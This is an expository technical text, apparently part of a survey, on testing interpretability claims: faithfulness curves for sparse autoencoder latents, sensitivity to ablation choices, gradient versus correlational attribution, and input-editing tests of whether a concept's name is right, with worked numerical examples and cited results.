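Curves for SAE latents usually show the share of the model's behaviour that remains. The tester picks a threshold, keeps every latent whose estimated effect exceeds it and ablates the others. Lowering the threshold step by step keeps more latents and traces out the curve. Marks and colleagues define the score of a set of latents C as

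faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the average output with only C kept, m(M) is the full model's output, and m(∅) is the output with everything ablated. If these are 3.4, 4 and 1, the score is 2.4/3, or 0.8. The plot of this score against the number of latents kept is an insertion curve, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Ablating C and keeping everything else gives the matching deletion curve.

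Rescaling makes models with different logits comparable, but the score becomes unstable if ablating everything barely changes the output. If the full model outputs 4, the fully ablated model outputs 3.8 and the circuit outputs 4.2, the score is 2, although the circuit's output differs from the full model's by only 0.2.

Most of these rankings use the absolute size of the effect, so a latent that lowers the output can rank as high as one that raises it. This is useful for finding everything that affects a behaviour, but ignoring the sign can make the curve less steep, as it can with Sobol indices.

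### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues tested their method on subject-verb agreement. For a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used four sentence structures and, within each, pairs of phrases that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They measured the curves on phrases they had not used to find the circuits.

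On average across the four structures, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's preference. With neurons instead of latents, it took about 1,500 to account for half. In the deletion curves, ablating a few nodes eliminated the preference, while it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. These counts leave out the earliest layers, which Marks and colleagues kept intact because latents there often respond to particular words, and the test phrases contained different words.

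Individual circuits also vary a good deal around the average. The most closely examined circuit, for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), had 86 nodes but a faithfulness of only 0.21. Its threshold was set high to keep the number of nodes manageable for manual labelling. A circuit small enough for a person to read may therefore explain much less of the behaviour than the circuit at the best point on the curve.

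Marks and colleagues also included nodes for the SAE error, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The SAEs left 1% to 15% of the activations' variance unexplained, and each layer and position had its own error node. The latents and the error together equal the original activation, so the curve describes the real model instead of a reconstruction. But nobody can name what an error node represents, and it can carry information in all 512 dimensions of the activation, while a latent carries one number.

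They therefore also drew the curves without the error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the running sum severely disrupted the model and limited how high the curve could rise, while removing only those in the attention layers and MLPs disrupted it less. This is the same problem as the reconstruction gap in image classifiers. A curve that includes the errors can rank the nodes correctly, but only the curve without them shows how much of the behaviour the latents explain by themselves.

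The team also used the latents to correct a classifier they had trained to tell professors from nurses, using short biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person examined the latents with the largest estimated effects and picked out those that seemed irrelevant to profession, and the team ablated them. On biographies with a balanced mix of genders, the classifier's accuracy on its worst group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, and to 89.0% after they retrained its last layer. A classifier trained on balanced data from the start reached 91.9%. This is good evidence that ablating these latents has the intended effect, because gender did not predict profession in the test data, and the test data played no part in the choice of latents.

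Later results with the same score were less consistent. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) measured circuits for temporarily ambiguous sentences. One circuit in Pythia-70M scored 3.48, while two in a Gemma model scored 0.07 and 0.23. Adding latents moved the scores towards 1 slowly and unevenly. When a curve moves up and down like this, a score from a single threshold is weak evidence about the circuit.

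### Scores that depend on the ablation

Such scores also depend on how the tester ablates everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the logit difference between the two names. They replaced whole components outside the circuit with their mean outputs, and treated each token position separately. Miller and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time:

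| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
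| Average the percentages of single prompts instead of dividing the two averages | Much higher |

To see why the last change matters, suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Both calculations are reasonable, but only the individual percentages show that the circuit does not match the model on either prompt. On the real prompts, a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the spread as well as the average.

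They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts can't be defined without specifying the ablation. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer whose weights were generated by a compiler, so its algorithm was known exactly. The network computes what fraction of the earlier characters are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling from another input puts the same information back, so the connection can be left out.

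Three automated search methods appeared to make mistakes when earlier researchers searched with resampled values but compared the results with a circuit defined by zero ablation. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both. The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what the researcher is explaining. For the Mary and John sentences, the explanation under zero ablation includes whatever leads the model to predict a name at all, while mean ablation leaves that information in place, so the explanation covers only how the model picks the right name.

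These experiments covered attention heads and MLPs, but the same argument applies to SAE latents that are always on.

The problem persists in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour into a smaller circuit, tested circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions. When the test used mean values instead of values from an altered prompt, two circuits, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists "optimal ablation" as another option besides zero, mean and resampled values. It uses the constant that least harms the model's predictions.

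### Why correlations cannot fix the effect of an edit

Many researchers choose latents without using gradients or ablation. They score latents by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour across many prompts, then steer the model with the high-scoring latents or ablate them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examine whether this score can predict the effect of steering or ablation.

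Observations of latents and outputs cannot, in general, show what editing a latent would do, because different models can produce identical observations. Suppose latents A and B have the same coefficient on every prompt, and the output always equals that coefficient. Three rules fit the data perfectly: output = A, output = B, and output = 5A − 4B. On a prompt where both coefficients are 2, setting A to zero lowers the output by 2 under the first rule, by 0 under the second and by 10 under the third. More prompts of the same kind would not help, because the two coefficients would still be equal, and editing A alone creates a combination that the data do not contain.

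Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an edit moves the average activation in a direction in which the prompts never vary, the observations are compatible with any first-order effect, positive or negative. The proof allows the true response to be any of a broad class of functions, and stronger assumptions could narrow the range of possible effects. In their tests, they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, grouped by task, answer and length, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which those prompts varied. More prompts would cover more directions, but would not separate latents that always occur together.

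The gradient shows which rule a given model follows because it is computed from the network itself rather than from the prompts' natural variation. In the example, the gradient with respect to A is 1, 0 or 5, depending on the rule.

Guo and colleagues then compare this gradient estimate with a linear probe, a straight-line fit of the output to the latent's activity. The slope of the line, multiplied by the size of the edit, gives the change that the probe implies. They show that the gap between the two predictions has exactly three parts:

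- Curvature: the slope of a line fitted across prompts can differ from the model's average local slope.
- Other activity: the probe credits a latent with the effects of whatever varies along with it, as it would credit A with the effect of B.
- Uneven edits: an ablation changes the activation most where the latent is strongest, and the output may be more sensitive there.

The third part also affects how a tester should average. Suppose a latent has coefficients of 4, 0, 0 and 0 on four prompts, and the gradient along its direction is 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the others. Ablating the latent lowers the output by 4 on the first prompt, for an average effect of −1. Multiplying the average edit of −1 by the average gradient of 0.25 gives only −0.25. The tester should therefore multiply edit and gradient for each prompt, then average the products. In the experiments, the difference between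 the two methods was larger than the product of the averages for 17% to 52% of the selected latents, depending on the model.

### Comparing the predictions with real edits

Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, completing patterns and simple arithmetic. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755. The output was the log-probability of the answer, in units of its standard deviation within the task.

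For single latents set to zero, the gradient prediction had the same sign as the real effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe:

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with real effect, gradient | Correlation with real effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
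| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's figures are below the 50% expected from guessing because it often predicted no change, which counted as a wrong sign. It read only the last token of the prompt, and many latents were active only at earlier tokens. When Guo and colleagues fitted probes to activity averaged over the whole prompt, this problem nearly disappeared. But those probes still overstated the effects, and the sign they predicted differed from the gradient estimate's for 16% to 54% of latents. The gap in the table therefore exaggerates a real weakness of correlational methods in general.

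On the two Gemma models, the gradient nearly always predicted the sign of a latent's effect correctly, but its predictions were only moderately correlated with the size of the real effect. The correlation matters more than the sign for an attribution curve, since the curve depends on the order of the latents. Ranking latents by the gradient would be useful but could put some well out of place.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, a discovery score designed to allow for dependence between latents, selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the latent it ranked first raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first ablation changed the activation four times as much. The gradient predicted both effects closely. In standardised units,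 it predicted 0.012 for the latent ranked first, where the actual effect was 0.015, and 0.224 for the latent ranked 23rd, where the actual effect was 0.201.

Guo and colleagues call this example post hoc because they wrote the rule for choosing it after seeing their overall results. The rule required a task where the gradient-based selection had done better, and only one case qualified. The same latent had much smaller effects on the other two prompts they show, raising "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 and "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629. The example shows what can go wrong with a discovery score, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

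### Choosing latents for larger edits

The gradient is most reliable for small edits. Guo and colleagues tested this by steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation. They had 28 combinations of model and task with at least two candidate latents, and checked how often each score ranked first the latent with the strongest response per unit of steering. Random choice would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28:

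| Size of the steering edit | Gradient | FDFI | Probe slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the latent's score | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| The latent's highest observed activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Twice that activation | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Five times that activation | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The perfect result in the first row is not very surprising, because a gradient is by definition the response to a very small edit, and the gradients and responses came from the same prompts. The later rows are more informative. At the highest activation observed in normal use, the gradient still identified the right latent more than half the time, but at five times that level it did little better than chance.

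Attribution curves usually remove several latents together, so Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten latents on some prompts and ablated each whole set on other prompts. The gradient-based sets had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but this advantage was not statistically reliable once the uncertainty from the choice of tasks was included.

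This comparison somewhat favours the gradient, because it was used to choose sets with a large predicted ablation effect and the test measured ablation effects. Using new prompts rules out simple overfitting, but a larger effect is not always better. A set that also damages unrelated abilities could score highly, so anyone who wants to remove one behaviour needs to measure those abilities too.

### Latents near the selection cutoff

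The SAE itself is a separate source of instability. A TopK SAE gives every latent a score, keeps the k highest positive scores as coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three latents have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. If an edit at an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.2, the third latent takes its place. The coefficients change from 5, 3 and 0 to 5, 0 and 2.9, although no score moved by more than 0.2.

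An attribution graph estimates how each latent at one layer affects the latents at the next. The usual graph predicts how far each score will move but keeps the original selection of latents, so in this example it would predict coefficients of 5, 2.8 and 0. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often such predictions are wrong. Using five public pairs of TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, Li scaled one latent's coefficient at a time by 0, 0.5 or 0.9 and recomputed the latents at the next layer.

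Setting a latent to zero changed which latents the next SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Even a 10% reduction changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases. When zeroing a latent changed the selection, the latents that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. The effect is specific to this kind of cutoff, because in an SAE that keeps every positive score, coefficients pass smoothly through zero. In that SAE, latents crossing zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

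Li's remedy, the margin graph, applies the predicted change to every score and then selects the top k again. He measured error on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. For ablations on one pair of SAEs, the median error was 0.739 with the usual graph and 0.121 with the margin graph.

The advantage shrank when he ablated several latents together, as a deletion curve does. When he removed all 16 selected latents at once, the margin graph's error was 0.670, against 0.631 for the usual graph. Integrated gradients followed by a new selection kept the error to at most 0.124 on the same pair for every set size tested. But rerunning the model gives the exact answer, and on a graphics processor it was faster than building the margin graph for the number of edits in his timing tests.

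The margin graph predicted the latents better than the usual graph but predicted the model's behavior worse. Li put each graph's predicted coefficients back into the model on a subject-verb agreement task and compared the result with the real effect of the edit. The margin graph's average error was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The margin graph did worse because Li's test held the SAE error at its original value. When one latent replaces another, the reconstruction jumps but the model's own activation hardly moves, so the SAE error must jump the other way to compensate.

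Li did not test how the unstable selection affects rankings of latents, but his results suggest that the effect depends on what is ranked. A list of the next layer's latents that respond most to an edit can change substantially when the selection changes. A ranking of latents by their effect on the model's output should be less affected, because the model has no cutoff and its output responds to the whole activation, including the part the SAE leaves out.

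The cutoff can still affect that second ranking by changing the size of the edit. If the cutoff is 3, a latent with a score of 3.01 has a coefficient of 3.01 to remove, while one with a score of 2.99 has a coefficient of zero and so an attribution of zero. A slight change in the prompt could swap them. Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of such swaps, but a ranking from one prompt may depend on them. Latents just below the cutoff also account for much of what Li's graphs lose when he transfers them between training seeds.

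### Drawing a curve for SAE latents

Gradients are good enough to shortlist latents, but the curve should come from real ablations, since a curve with 50 steps takes only about 50 runs per prompt. As with image concepts, the prompts used for the curve should differ from those used to rank the latents.

Comparing the curve with the sum of the estimates shows where the latents interact or the approximation is inaccurate. In Guo and colleagues' Turkish example, ablating ten latents chosen by gradient raised the answer's standardised log-probability by 0.381, while the separate estimates added up to 0.479. The estimates got the direction right, but their sum was about a quarter too high.

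A shortlist can also miss important latents whose gradient is small, as in the levelling-off example. To estimate how many, the tester can ablate a random sample of the latents that were left out. If 5 of 100 sampled latents have effects large enough for the shortlist, and 2,000 latents were left out, about 100 important ones may be missing. Integrated gradients would then be worth the extra computation.

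For SAE latents, the choices to make before seeing results also include which token positions to use and whether to keep the SAE error. If two reasonable replacement values give top-20 lists that share only eight latents, those eight are better candidates for explaining the behaviour than either full list. Computing the same curve for an SAE with frozen random directions would show whether learned latents do any better than random ones.

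## Testing whether the concept's name is right

An attribution curve can show that the output depends on a direction, but not that the direction's name is right. To support the claim that a classifier relies on stripes, or that a language model uses sentiment, a tester has to change the stripes or the sentiment in the input and see how the network responds.

Suppose a classifier scores photographs for "husky", and a researcher names a direction "snow" because it is strong in pictures of snowy places. The direction is also strong in pictures with white walls or pale sand in the background, because it tracks background brightness. In a photograph of a husky in snow, the direction's coefficient is 2, and each unit adds 1.5 to the logit. The rest of the activation contributes 5, for a total of 8. Gradually removing the direction lowers the logit from 8 to 5 in a straight line. The line would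 be the same if the researcher had named the direction "bright background".

Snow in daylight is nearly always bright, so the tester needs pictures in which snow and brightness come apart:

| Background | Coefficient if the direction tracks snow | Coefficient if it tracks brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Snow in daylight | 2 | 2 |
| Snow at dusk | 2 | 0 |
| White sand in daylight | 0 | 2 |
| Dark grass | 0 | 0 |

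Only the dusk and sand pictures can show which name is right.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The "do" means that the tester sets the concept and leaves everything else in the scene unchanged, instead of selecting images that happen to contain it. If the tester has each image both with and without the concept, the effect is the average difference in output between the two versions.

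In the husky example, the tester could replace the snow with equally bright sand. If the direction tracks snow, the logit would fall from 8 to 5, so the causal concept effect of snow is 3. If the direction tracks brightness, the logit would stay at 8 and the effect is 0. Removing the direction lowers the logit by 3 in both cases.

Without the "do", the formula compares images that contain the concept with images that don't, so it also picks up whatever tends to accompany the concept. Goyal and colleagues measured this error on pictures of a single bar. The classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. Because they could repaint any bar, they knew the true effect of colour on each classifier:

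| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True effect | Difference without editing | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first classifier did not use colour, yet both other measures gave it some importance. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between colour and class. TCAV also does not account for the size of the gradient, so a negligible effect can score 1.00 if it always has the same sign.

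### Comparing the edit with the removal

Editing the input tests every route from the named concept to the output. Removing a direction tests only that direction, from one layer onwards. The combination of results is more informative than either alone:

| | Editing the named concept changes the output | Editing it does not change the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing the direction changes the output** | The name may be right, if the edit also changes the direction's coefficient | The output depends on the direction, but the name is probably wrong |
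| **Removing the direction does not change the output** | The network uses the named concept through other directions, or has a duplicate of this one | There is no sign that the network uses the concept on these inputs, though a backup could hide its role |

Agreement in the top left cell can be a coincidence. Suppose the husky network has a second direction that does track snow and adds 2 to the logit, with the rest now contributing 3. Replacing the snow with bright sand lowers the logit from 8 to 6, and removing the brightness direction lowers it from 8 to 5. Both tests find an effect, even though "snow" is the wrong name for the brightness direction. The tester can catch this error by measuring that direction's coefficient before and after the edit, because it stays at 2 even when the snow is gone.

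A stricter test restores the direction's original coefficient after the edit and reruns the later layers. The output should return to its original value if the direction carries the whole effect of snow, and stay as it was after the edit if the direction carries none of it.

### Editing images to test SAE latents

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents respond when someone edits the concept they are supposed to represent. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, two models that turn images into vectors. They took the concept names from human annotations of two collections, CUB (312 bird attributes) and COCO (80 categories of everyday objects).

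For each attribute, the procedure searched for latents that were active on the images annotators had marked with it. It scored each match by F1, which is high only if most of the images the latent is active on have the attribute and the latent is active on most of the images that have the attribute. An SAE can split an attribute among several latents, so the procedure could combine up to three, choosing each new one for the images the earlier ones had missed.

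They then used Flux2, an image generator, to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. In the bird pictures it changed one attribute, for example turning a solid breast into a spotted one. In the COCO pictures it erased every instance of one kind of object. After checks, 2,933 of 3,063 bird pairs and 2,534 of 9,000 COCO pairs remained.

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

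TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change in whether any latent matched to the added attribute is active, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. For example, a bird's solid breast might become spotted in 100 pairs. If the "spotted" latents switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, Δ_add is 0.35. If the "solid" latents switch off in 30 and on in 10, Δ_rem is −0.20, so the score, Δ_add − Δ_rem, is 0.55. A perfect score is 2 for the birds and 1 for COCO, where the edits only remove things.

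The score was close to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. Three older measures did not reliably distinguish these from trained SAEs, and one of them scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones.

More importantly, matching the annotations did not guarantee a response to the edits. With TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird vectors, the match improved up to 2,048 latents, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs, the two scores rose together on the birds. On COCO, their correlation was near zero when several latents could share an attribute, and negative when each attribute had only one. Discovered concepts are usually named from the inputs where they are strongest, which is the same kind of evidence that the match uses.

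The best single match for "sports ball" was a latent whose four most activating images were all tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball and no "sports ball" label. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the latent confuses the ball with tennis in general. Erasing the ball from a tennis picture would test this directly, because the latent should switch off if it detects balls but stay on if it detects tennis. Latents matched to "orange upperparts" were strongest on orange birds, but three of the top four were orange on their undersides, so "orange" would have been a better name than the annotators' more specific one.

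The TAPAScore treats a latent as active whenever its value is above zero, so a fall from 5 to 0.1 counts as no change. Klotz and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they consider a latent poorly separated if different strengths stand for different concepts. A graded curve depends on strength, however, so anyone using both should also record how far the coefficient moves. The score tests whether a name fits a latent. It involves no classifier, so a removal test is still needed to show that some output depends on that latent.

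Latents matched to unedited attributes also switched on or off, in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. Klotz and colleagues regard this as low, but with 40 unedited attributes, 21% would mean that about eight appeared to change. Switches in random directions cancel out in the TAPAScore, so they can't explain a high score, but they weaken the claim that a latent responds only to its own attribute. The cause could be either the latents or unintended changes in the edited image.

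### One set of edits for six video detectors

A tester who prepares the edits without using the network under test can use the same edits on several networks. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) did this in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* with detectors of crimes and accidents in surveillance video. These detectors take features from a frozen encoder such as CLIP as input, so the edits change those features rather than the pixels.

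A vision-language model first described each video as a graph of chains from agents to actions to outcomes, such as from police officers to an arrest to a restrained person. One network learned to predict this graph from the video's features. A diffusion model learned to add noise to the features and then restore them using the graph as a guide. Restoring the features with part of the graph missing gives the edited features.

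The main edit removed every chain that led to an outcome, and the control removed the same number of nodes at random. The table gives the resulting loss, in percentage points, in ranking accuracy, which is the chance that an anomalous frame scores higher than a normal one. The last two columns come from a second generator that D'Amicantonio and Bondarev built to show what can go wrong.

| Detector | Outcome chains removed | Random nodes removed | Outcome chains, second generator | Random nodes, second generator |
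|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGFN | 6.78 | −1.45 | 8.76 | 17.95 |
| UR-DMU | 5.21 | −0.68 | −2.10 | 9.88 |
| RTFM | 6.77 | 0.86 | −0.46 | 42.48 |
| DSANet | 4.23 | −1.22 | 42.81 | 13.53 |
| VadCLIP | 6.47 | 1.13 | 32.75 | 12.58 |
| GlanceVAD | 5.09 | 0.37 | 9.31 | 9.56 |

With the first generator, removing the outcome chains did more damage than the random control removals on all six detectors. The confidence intervals for the difference are wide but exclude zero. Regenerating the features with the complete graph lowered performance by at most 0.30 points, so the losses do not come from regeneration itself. The size of the edit doesn't explain them either, because the random removals moved the features about as far.

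The second generator's training also pushed the features without outcome chains away from the originals. Random removals then did more damage than removing the outcome chains on four of the six detectors, because the detectors were reacting to strange features. Without the random removals as a control, DSANet's loss of 42.81 points would look like the strongest evidence in the table.

Such influences also affect the first generator. The network that predicts the graph was also trained to separate complete graphs from those without outcome chains, and when the researchers dropped this objective, the difference from the control disappeared. The objective also used labels to keep the two versions similar for normal videos. The edit may therefore have been stronger on anomalous videos by design, which would lower ranking accuracy. However, removing the outcome chains also shifted the detectors'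 raw scores on normal videos several times more than the control did, although it moved the features less.

The name "outcome chain" has little support. When three vision-language models described the same videos, the links they drew between agents, actions and outcomes had an F1 agreement of only 0.14 to 0.25. Even the links for two different videos of the same type of crime or accident had an agreement of 0.11 to 0.17. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev accept that the chains are specific to one model's description of the scene, and do not claim to have removed a concept.

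Using six detectors makes it unlikely that the edits' effects depend on a quirk of one detector. But all six use the same CLIP features, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate replications would be. Detectors can also respond differently to the same edit. Replacing the scene's content with incorrect content lowered DSANet's score by 37.52 points and UR-DMU's by only 4.03.

### Effects carried by absent concepts

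In some networks, the concepts have names from the start. A concept bottleneck model learns to predict concepts that people have labelled, then computes its output from those predictions alone. Accurate predictions are evidence that the names are right, but the output may still depend on concepts other than those the model predicts are present.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, measure this as

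inactive share = total effect of absent concepts / total effect of all concepts

where the totals add up the sizes of the effects, ignoring their signs. On the CUB birds, they set each of 112 attributes to "absent" in turn and recorded how far the output moved. In a standard concept bottleneck model, attributes that the labels marked as absent carried 58.4% of the effect, even though the model predicted attributes with 97.7% accuracy. In their own architecture, CCW-Net, the share was 8.7%.

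An absent attribute can have an effect because the model rarely gives it a probability of exactly zero. Many tiny effects can add up to a large share of the total. If 90 absent attributes each move the output by 0.02 and 22 present ones each move it by 0.06, the inactive share is 1.8/3.12, or 58%. A list of the present attributes would contain the 22 largest effects but miss more than half of the total. CCW-Net's low share is partly due to its design, which shrinks absent concepts towards a zero vector that contributes nothing.

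Their aircraft experiment has only four concepts, so tiny effects cannot add up in this way. The network steers one aircraft behind another. The steered aircraft is always in either lead or lag pursuit and either climbing or diving, so exactly two concepts are present at a time. An earlier design, CW-Net, identified the correct concept in the two pairs with 91% and 98% accuracy, but the present concepts accounted for only 50% of the effect, which is what an even spread across all four would give. In CCW-Net they accounted for 94.5%, or 88.1% without the training terms meant to align concepts with outputs. In a separate test, corrupting 10% of the concept labels reduced the present concepts' share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy stayed at about 96%.

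One of those training terms penalises any change in the output when a "present" version replaces an absent concept, which is hard to reconcile with the causal concept effect. A bird classifier that fully satisfied this term would not respond to an added yellow belly, even for a species identified by its yellow belly. Rountree and colleagues state that they measure the effects of the model's concepts on its output and make no claims about editing the input. A low inactive share therefore shows that the output depends on the concepts the model reports, but testing whether those concepts are named correctly still requires editing the input.

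### Objections to editing the input

An edit often changes more than the concept. Replacing snow with sand can also alter the light on the dog's fur. Even erasing an object is difficult. Klotz and colleagues rejected 36% of the COCO pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still there, so they kept only COCO pairs that a person had approved. For the birds, they reviewed only the pairs that the check had flagged, and a blind recheck suggests that about 10% of the unflagged pairs are faulty. A tester can also make a comparison edit, such as replacing the snow with different snow. If this changes the output as much as replacing it with sand does, the editing process is probably responsible.

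Generators can also reproduce the correlation that the edit is supposed to break. Goyal and colleagues trained theirs on the classifier's own data, and they warn that such a model might add a car whenever it is asked for a bicycle. For the bars, where the true effect of colour was 0.58, they estimated 0.59 when they generated both pictures in each pair, but 0.30 when they compared a real picture with a generated one. Edited images can also be out-of-distribution, so editing the input instead of the activations does not remove that problem.

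They propose two checks on a generator. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing an irrelevant dummy concept should have almost none. With their generator on coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 for the class, where the maximum was about 0.2, and 0.003 for the dummy concept. A generator that fails either check is unusable, but passing both does not prove its other estimates correct.

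A tester cannot change some concepts without changing others. A bird's breast cannot be both solid and spotted, so adding one pattern removes the other. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their basic definition of the effect can fail for such concepts, but a tester can instead compare the effects of two specific values, such as solid and spotted. Klotz and colleagues did not add objects to the COCO scenes because an object such as a car would look out of place in many of them. When a concept is part of another by definition, as horses are part of a horse race, no edit can separate them, and a tester should choose a name that covers both.

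### Benchmarks with known effects

Human editors avoid a generator's errors. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise). The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled every aspect of each text, and another five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label agreed with the intended change.

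Because the pairs are available, anyone can run a model on both texts and measure the actual effect. Abraham and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model they had trained to predict the star rating. Changing an aspect from negative to positive raised the ratings by:

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
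| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT gave more weight to service and ambiance than people did. An explanation based on human weights would therefore be wrong about the model, even if all the aspects were named correctly.

Each explanation method was graded by comparing the effect it predicted for each pair with the actual effect. The best method overall was a simple baseline, which found another real review with the labels that the edited text should have and used the difference between the model's outputs for the original and that review as its prediction. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did worse, but the comparison was uneven because only the baseline knew which change to predict. A method that repeatedly projects a concept out of the activations had the same disadvantage, yet it tied with the baseline when only the direction of the effects was compared, not their size. This is some evidence that removing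 directions can predict the effect of a real edit, but those directions came from labelled examples rather than from concept discovery.

Human edits are not perfectly isolated either. Many of the rewrites changed a large part of the text, and the labels cover only four aspects, so an editor could have changed the tone or length without anyone recording it.

The pairs can still test a discovered concept, although Abraham and colleagues did not use them for this. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in BERT and names it "food quality". Changing a review's opinion of the food from negative to positive should change the direction's coefficient, while changing its opinion of the service should not. If both edits change the coefficient equally, "satisfaction" is a better name. The researcher can then keep the food edit but restore the original coefficient. If the rise in the predicted rating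 shrinks from 1.9 to 0.5 stars, about 1.4 stars of the effect pass through this direction.
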